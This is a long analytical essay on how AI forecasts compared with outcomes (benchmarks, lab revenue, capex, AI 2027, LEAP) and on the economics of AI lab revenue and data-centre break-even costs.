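Both groups were far too cautious. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four. If the questions had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied together to give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI.

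The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they were more optimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

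The typical participant in either group was less accurate than two simple rules: extrapolating the trend and assuming no change. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore only weak evidence that extrapolation works best for AI, where assuming no change would have done badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. That gives weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but not that it beat extrapolating the trend.

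The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about the risks of the coming century. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore only a weak reason to believe someone's date for AGI.

Participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, even though they could win money for accuracy, according to a review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

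### AI Digest's survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, while the survey was open, so some starting values changed partway through.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
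|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
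| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
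| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judges the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and about 13 points too low on OSWorld. Some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench, and many thought labs would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench, where they expected labs to compete hard and scores to climb quickly towards the maximum. A few predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven problems.

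The median respondent leaned the right way on two of the three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, but the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and the outcomes also depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own models.

The revenue miss matters more to an investor. Part of it came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was out of date. The three labs' combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about two fifths of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

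Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which is much lower when sales are growing fast. Only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, and 22 of them did not make clear which figure they meant. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes initially making this mistake in a post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. Cotra forecast $17 billion, which was close to the labs' total revenue for 2025 but little more than half the annualised figure. Cotra later decided that the confusion probably hadn't affected the forecast, because it came from multiplying the survey's starting value by a growth rate.

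Cotra still finished third in the survey, so a forecaster can rank high overall despite a large error on the question that matters most to a buyer of AI shares.

The respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If such people underestimated revenue, a more sceptical group would probably not have done better. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did just as well on the survey, so accurate benchmark forecasts do not support the 2030 date, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) suggests that, naively, they put AI on track for it.

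AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and covers developments up to the end of the year, so it can't be fully scored until January 2027. Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 give an early indication. Cotra predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a gain of 20 points rather than the predicted 15. Cotra also listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow.

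The revenue forecast for the same three labs was $110 billion, with a 60% chance that the total would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. At the end of November, OpenAI was contributing about $50 billion, well below its own target, so the underestimates of 2025 don't mean that every forecast of AI revenue is too low.

### The pace of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate coding and then become far more capable than people during 2027. It included enough numerical predictions for its creators at the AI Futures Project to grade it. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

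A pace of 1x means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5x means it is moving half as fast. For example, in *AI 2027* the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which is a pace of about 0.2x if every point counts equally. Pace can also be measured by how long something takes. In the scenario, the leading lab was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is a pace of about 0.33x.

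The average depends heavily on how the graders combine such figures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly growing as predicted. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see why the results differ, suppose the seven computing predictions are at 1x and the other eight, spread over four categories, are at 0.5x. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 0.73x, while the average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6x. Averaging by category is a reasonable choice if one cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies install.

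The choice has a large effect on the date. The scenario reaches full automation of coding about 21 months after publication, so at a constant pace the wait is:

months from April 2025 = 21 / pace

At 58% of the forecast pace, automating coding would take 36 months, until April 2028. At 84%, it would take 25 months, until May 2027. The graders also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their adjusted date to mid-2028.

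In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in the questions rather than faster progress. The group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and removing those would raise the average. It had also dropped computing predictions for late 2025, which may have lowered the average.

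Whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on which version of it is checked. Progress in coding time horizons was 1.04x that of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, which is about on schedule. But it was only 0.66x that of the trajectory on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error, and by that measure progress was about a third behind.

The forecasters have also moved their dates repeatedly. Over the course of 2025, they came to expect slower progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The AI Futures Project's list of posts includes a further update, dated 10 November, whose title says that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. Revising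 a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a date that can move by more than a year within a few months is a poor basis for building a data centre that needs many years of customers.

*AI 2027* was also wrong about how close the competition between labs would be. It described one lab three to nine months ahead of the others, but the graders estimated the real lead among the top US labs at zero to two months. This matters for profits because closely matched labs have less power to charge high prices, even if the technology advances as fast as the optimists expect.

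### Two early tests of LEAP

The LEAP panel's forecasts are newer, and few have come due. The first test is the experts' forecast that AI would reach a 3.4-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. In May, it had nearly done so, at 3.1 hours.

The experts seem to have extended the old trend almost exactly. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December takes 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or about seven months per doubling, which was METR's original estimate. But their forecast of eight hours by 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports from the same survey, implies an abrupt slowdown after December, with each doubling taking more than two years. The measurement in May suggests that the December forecast will prove too low, but the slowdown they predicted after that has yet to be tested.

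The second test is about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median estimate of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

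In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof and a version of it that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the solution.

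The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. AI succeeded in September 2026, before all three deadlines, so the Brier scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. A reader who saw only the 2040 forecast would think the experts had done better than they did. The 2027 forecast is much more useful for judging whether they foresaw the speed of progress.

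The wording of a question can delay its official answer. LEAP's question resolves when the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If people solve a problem with AI's help, a panel of five mathematicians decides whether the help was substantial. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of an answer before 2030.

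Both tests exaggerate how cautious the panel is in general. If experts say that something will probably happen by 2040, an early success in 2026 can show that they underestimated progress, but we would have to wait until 2040 to learn that they had overestimated it. The questions that have already resolved therefore include too many underestimates. A fairer test will come at the end of 2027, when a whole group of LEAP's forecasts falls due, whether or not the predicted events have happened.

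### Where the optimists were wrong

Executives have often given dates that were too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best models still failed about a fifth of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Musk has since changed his date to the end of 2026. Anthropic predicted Nobel-level AI by early 2027, which is still a little way off. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wanted a more precise one with intermediate milestones. Such milestones would let investors see that a forecast is failing before they have paid for the data centres.

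Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", has a mixed record. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Investment had exceeded the essay's projections, but the revenue that is supposed to pay for it had fallen short. In March 2026 the most generous estimate of revenue was about $60 billion a year, against the roughly $100 billion Aschenbrenner had sketched. The prediction rated wrong was that freely available models would fall far behind, but they were three to six months behind and much cheaper.

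Optimists also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By February 2026, its creators thought that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Most of this error was in the starting value, which they had since revised down, not the rate of growth. The gap may have narrowed since then. METR's best guess about Anthropic implies that AI made progress there about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.2), though this is not quite the quantity that *AI 2027* predicted.

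Forecasts of commercial use have missed too. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents that complete the purchase, and that advertisers would spend $5 billion on reaching such agents. A year later, its editors could not confirm either part and recorded a miss.

### Analysts' forecasts of capex

Professional analysts were most wrong about spending. According to Goldman Sachs, consensus estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest AI spenders would raise their capital spending by about 20% that year. Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. Over two years, annual growth of 20% raises spending by 44%, while annual growth of 50% raises it by 125%.

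This record gives investors a reason to expect capex above the consensus, at least while the boom lasts, but not to expect higher profits. Hyperscalers set their own capex, so an underestimate shows that they became more ambitious than analysts expected, but it isn't direct evidence about customer demand. Suppose analysts expect a company to spend $120 billion and it spends $150 billion. Chipmakers sell more than expected, but the company needs 25% more profit from its data centres to earn the same return.

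Two years is also a short record. Extending the previous year's growth would have worked better in 2025, but it would fail badly in the year the boom ends.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster who gives a range is claiming to know how uncertain the future is. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tested this claim by asking readers of a personal website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, readers gave a 90% confidence interval, a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Before anyone knew the answers, Carlini (2025) concluded in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the readers were overconfident.

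If one person predicts that AI will beat between 60% and 70% of contestants in a programming competition, and another predicts between 80% and 95%, at most one of them can be right. On Carlini's example question, readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. Well-calibrated readers would have been right about 90% of the time, and anyone could have been certain of being right by answering "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

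The respondents were readers of one website, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) helps show how much the problem matters among experts. It finds that 49% of the total variation comes from the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. An investor who relies on one typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half the variance. Including it makes the range about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 1/0.49), even if every expert has judged their own uncertainty correctly.

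### What forecasters underestimated and overestimated

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved | Underestimated |
| Cybersecurity benchmark, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Underestimated |
| Computer-use benchmark, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Underestimated |
| Hard mathematics benchmark, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
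| AI help with a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Achieved in September 2026 | Underestimated |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably underestimated |
| Revenue of three labs, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underestimated |
| Growth in capex, 2024 and 2025 | About 20% a year | Over 50% a year | Underestimated |
| Software benchmark, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Overestimated |
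| AI's speed-up of research, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Above its assumed starting level | About the starting level | Overestimated |
| Lead of the top US lab, late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | Overestimated |
| Americans most concerned about technology, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | Overestimated |
| Retail sales through AI agents, 2026 | Over 5% at a major retailer | Not established | Overestimated |

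## Turning capability into revenue

Epoch AI found that forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were right about benchmarks but expected only half the revenue that labs reached. A lab's revenue is the number of its customers multiplied by how much each one uses and the price. Better models can raise all three. But firms may adopt AI slowly or have to check everything it produces, rivals may force prices down, and users may keep most of the benefit.

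### What the labs earn now

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the amended prospectus the company filed on 2 November. Four quarters at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion. But growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter from 144% in the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

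OpenAI is smaller but grew at about the same rate. It told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

The Week gives a third figure, Anthropic's $16.3 billion, as revenue for the first half of 2026 in one passage and for the first nine months in another. The first half is correct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes accounts only up to 30 June, and Rijo gives the six-month total as $16,286 million. Adding the third quarter's $16,956 million gives $33,242 million, which matches the nine-month total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The period matters because $16.3 billion over six months is a pace of about $33 billion a year, but over nine months it is about $22 billion.

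Annualised revenue needs more care than quarterly revenue because it can be based on a single good month. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, after telling investors a month earlier that it was about $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. If sales grew smoothly by 50% a quarter, revenue of $10 billion for July to September implies about $4.3 billion in October, or $52 billion a year. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so growth may have stalled in the autumn, though the October and November figures are rounded and come from press reports.

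### How Anthropic lost $104 billion, or made $4 billion

Anthropic's result for the first nine months of 2026 depends on what one counts. The figures below come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$104.0 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of the company's convertible notes |
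| Operating result | −$1.3 billion | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating result | +$4.1 billion | The same, without staff pay in shares and some other items |

Convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, explain most of the gap. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and may swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, the note becomes worth $500 million, and the company must record the extra $400 million as a loss, even though it has paid out nothing. Its other shareholders bear a cost, because the investor can get a $500 million stake for $100 million, but the loss is unrelated to whether customers pay enough to cover the costs of serving them.

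For Anthropic, these changes in value came to $94.3 billion over the nine months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* shows the same charge growing from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025 as the company's valuation rose. Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as if investors had already converted them, which means counting the extra shares and ignoring the loss. He also points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

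The operating result is the best of the three for judging whether selling AI is profitable. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted figure makes the company look more profitable because it excludes staff pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders. Even so, the adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

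OpenAI's position is much worse on any measure. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Two labs with models of similar ability can therefore have very different finances.

### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Most of this money comes from the cloud companies' customers, so the 48% does not measure circular financing. The Week's description of Anthropic as relying on the three companies for almost half of its revenue could wrongly suggest that they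 are the main buyers.

The labs' revenue figures are harder to compare because the labs count cloud sales differently. Anthropic counts everything the cloud customer pays as revenue and treats the platform's fee as a marketing cost, while OpenAI reports some cloud sales after deducting the fee, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it is following accounting rules because it sets the price and provides the service.

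Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At that rate, subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by $1.3 billion, or 8%. The reduction may be larger, since fees to all sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that entire increase would lower revenue by 17%. Even a 17% cut to third-quarter revenue would leave Anthropic with about $14 billion, well ahead of OpenAI.

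A bigger worry for investors is that some customers may be spending money they have raised rather than earned. The Week reports Anthropic's disclosure that "a significant portion" of its customers are AI startups that depend on venture funding. These startups could provide a large share of Anthropic's revenue, or only a small share if most have small accounts. If they provided 20% of revenue and a fall in venture funding halved their spending, Anthropic would lose 10% of its revenue, or $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

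Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, in which case some of Anthropic's sales are helping to create future competition.

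*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can cut their use with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter pace. Customers' freedom to leave makes the revenue fragile, but it also makes it better evidence of demand, because those who keep paying presumably think the product is worth the price.

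### A projection from capability

The revenue curve that the AI Futures Project uses to date the Automated Coder can also be used to project revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue later = revenue now × 10^(rise in ECI / 15)

Each extra point on the index then goes with about 17% more revenue. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the formula multiplies revenue by 8.6 in a year. Applied to Anthropic's $67.8 billion, this gives about $580 billion by the third quarter of 2027. The table compares this figure with the results of other assumptions.

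| Assumption | Growth in a year | Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold per 15 points, ECI rises 14 points | 8.6 times | $580 billion |
| Tenfold per 15 points, ECI rises 28 points | 74 times | $5.0 trillion |
| AI Futures Project's own median growth rates | 5 to 7 times | $340–475 billion |
| Anthropic keeps growing 47% a quarter | 4.6 times | $310 billion |
| Tenfold per 30 points, ECI rises 14 points | 2.9 times | $200 billion |
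| Goldman Sachs's growth rate for 2027 | 2.6 times | $180 billion |

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027 and over $600 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion* (2026). Goldman was the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale and had a strong incentive to be optimistic, yet the formula reaches Goldman's 2030 figure about three years earlier. If capability stays on trend, Goldman's 2027 forecast implies that revenue rises tenfold for every 34 points of capability, instead of the formula's 15.

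The second row shows that the formula can't hold if AI progress accelerates sharply, because one company's revenue would equal about 4% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. An investor who believes METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic therefore can't simply plug that faster rate into the formula.

Recent results also fit the formula poorly. It implies growth of 71% a quarter, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and then 47%. The underlying problem is that capability and revenue have both risen steadily over the same few years, and a neat curve will appear to link any two quantities that do so. The AI Futures Project's forecasters knew the fit left out other causes of growth, such as the share of computing power that labs use to serve customers and the margin they earn on it. They chose growth of five to seven times a year because they expected a slowdown.

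The first obstacle to the $580 billion projection could be a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent. On the projected path, revenue would total about $309 billion over the twelve months to September 2027. At the same ratio, that would require about $180 billion of computing. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases due in those twelve months total $69.8 billion, according to CNN Chile. Anthropic can rent more at short notice, but such rentals pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. It could instead earn more from each dollar of computing if models become cheaper to run and prices hold up.

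### When lower prices raise revenue

Prices for a given level of ability are falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If a lab cuts its price to a thirteenth, customers must use 13 times as much for its revenue to stay the same.

Economists describe how strongly use responds to price by its elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises use by about 1% and revenue hardly changes. If the elasticity stays constant over a large price cut, then:

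revenue after / revenue before = 13^(elasticity − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.2, use grows almost 22-fold and revenue rises by two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.8, use grows less than eightfold and revenue falls by 40%. The first case is more likely where cheap AI opens up new uses, such as having agents test every change to a program overnight. A company that wants to translate its old manuals is closer to the second case, because it needs to translate them only once, however cheap translation becomes.

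Anthropic's results show a much smaller effect from falling prices so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Other changes, mainly heavier use, added about $6 billion. Revenue was therefore around 3% lower than it would have been without the cuts and discounts, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall in price over a year is equivalent to 47% a quarter. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while Anthropic's customers keep moving to better models. A lab can keep its average price high as long as its customers keep doing this.

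Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a lab can charge more for a better closed model. If they trail the best closed models by three to six months, they are 3.5 to 7 ECI points behind at the current pace. Suppose a task costs $1 on an open-weight model and $4 on the best closed one. The closed lab keeps only the customers for whom the extra points are worth at least $3 a task. These may include a bank looking for flaws in its software, but not a shop sorting its email. As models improve, open-weight ones become good enough for more jobs, and the closed lab has to find harder work that customers will pay for.

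Closed labs are also undercutting one another. Jin reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI could gain market share this way while the industry's total revenue falls.

Much of the value also goes to people who pay nothing. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others use it for free. Someone who would have paid $50 a month but uses the free version gains that $50, and OpenAI gets none of it. Advertising could recover some of this value, but Landymore puts OpenAI's advertising business in August at $1 billion a year, less than a dollar a year for each non-paying user.

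### Whether customers benefit

Future revenue depends on whether AI saves customers more than it costs them. If an AI is unreliable, people have to check its work, and a benchmark score doesn't include the time that takes. Suppose an AI succeeds four times out of five at a task that takes a person eight hours. If the person can check the result in one hour and redoes the failures, the task takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 8, or 2.6 hours, which saves 5.4 hours. If checking takes six hours, the saving is only 0.4 hours. At $100 an hour, the AI saves $540 of labor per task in the first case and $40 in the second.

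Epoch AI came closer to measuring this kind of usefulness in November 2026, when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and work that falls short of an employee's can still save time. But a 17-point gap between models with nearly the same ECI score is a good reason to doubt any formula that converts ECI scores directly into revenue.

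The share of US businesses using AI reached 25% in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by The Week. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over a similar period, so new adopters explain only a small part of that growth. Heavier use by existing customers explains much more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A forecaster who tracks only the number of firms using AI would miss most of the growth, and would also miss the first signs of a fall if large customers cut back.

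Benefits are harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The question counts tiny and huge effects alike, so the share could stay flat while gains at the heaviest users grew. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported cost savings below 10%. Bain concluded from this that "the value didn't arrive". But a saving of 8% would be excellent for many firms, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what they spent to get it.

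The best-known sceptical figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The 95% referred to specialised tools built into a firm's work. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes, as failures, organisations that had never run a pilot, and one in four of those that had run one succeeded. The researchers also judged success largely by what users and executives told them, and 5% of 52 organisations is fewer than three. The report is reasonable evidence that firms struggled to fit early tools into their work, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

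Productivity estimates are a more serious challenge to the optimists. The Bank of England estimates that companies adopting AI have raised their productivity by just 0.5% over three years, according to The Week. Goldman's 2030 revenue forecast for Anthropic equals about 0.5% of last year's world output. If AI raised world output by only 0.5%, customers would have to pay Anthropic the whole gain for it to meet that forecast, leaving nothing for its rivals or themselves. The early average may understate later gains, since it includes many light users and firms that haven't yet reorganised their work. A 2% gain at firms producing half of world output would be worth about $1.2 trillion a year, twice Goldman's forecast.

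## Calculating the revenue that the spending needs

Data centres have to earn back their cost before their equipment wears out or goes out of date. An analyst can use their cost and lifespan to calculate the yearly revenue that would make the spending worthwhile, and then ask whether customers are likely to pay that much. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital popularised this approach in 2024 with the "$600 billion question". Cahn took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of about $150 billion, doubled them to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubled the result again so that computing would use only half of AI companies' revenue, which gave $600 billion. This calculation leaves out how long the chips last and what return investors require, both of which greatly affect the revenue needed.

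Such comparisons can also go out of date quickly. Futurism's *Cloud Burn* reports an estimate by the investor Kupperman that data centres built in 2025 would lose $40 billion of value a year while bringing in $15–20 billion of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in $27 billion, although they were also using data centres built in other years.

### Breaking even on one campus

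A data-centre campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about as much as 850,000 US homes, costs roughly $41 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. About $28 billion of this is for computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

The owner needs to recover this money and earn a return on whatever is still tied up. If an asset brings in the same amount every year, that amount has to be:

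yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the asset lasts. With a return of 8% and a life of five years, the equipment has to earn $7.0 billion a year. Spreading $28 billion evenly over five years gives $5.6 billion, and the other $1.4 billion is the investors' return. The buildings and power infrastructure last longer, so they have to earn only $1.3 billion a year over 20 years. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion if the campus runs at full power all year and pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $8.9 billion a year.

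The lifetimes, return and electricity price are illustrative assumptions, and the example leaves out staff, repairs and taxes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Equipment ($bn a year) | Buildings and power infrastructure | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | 10.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Equipment lasts 6 years | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
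| Investors require 12% | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| Buildings cost $15 billion | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 |

The equipment's lifespan matters most. Cutting it from five years to three adds $3.9 billion a year, more than six times the electricity bill.

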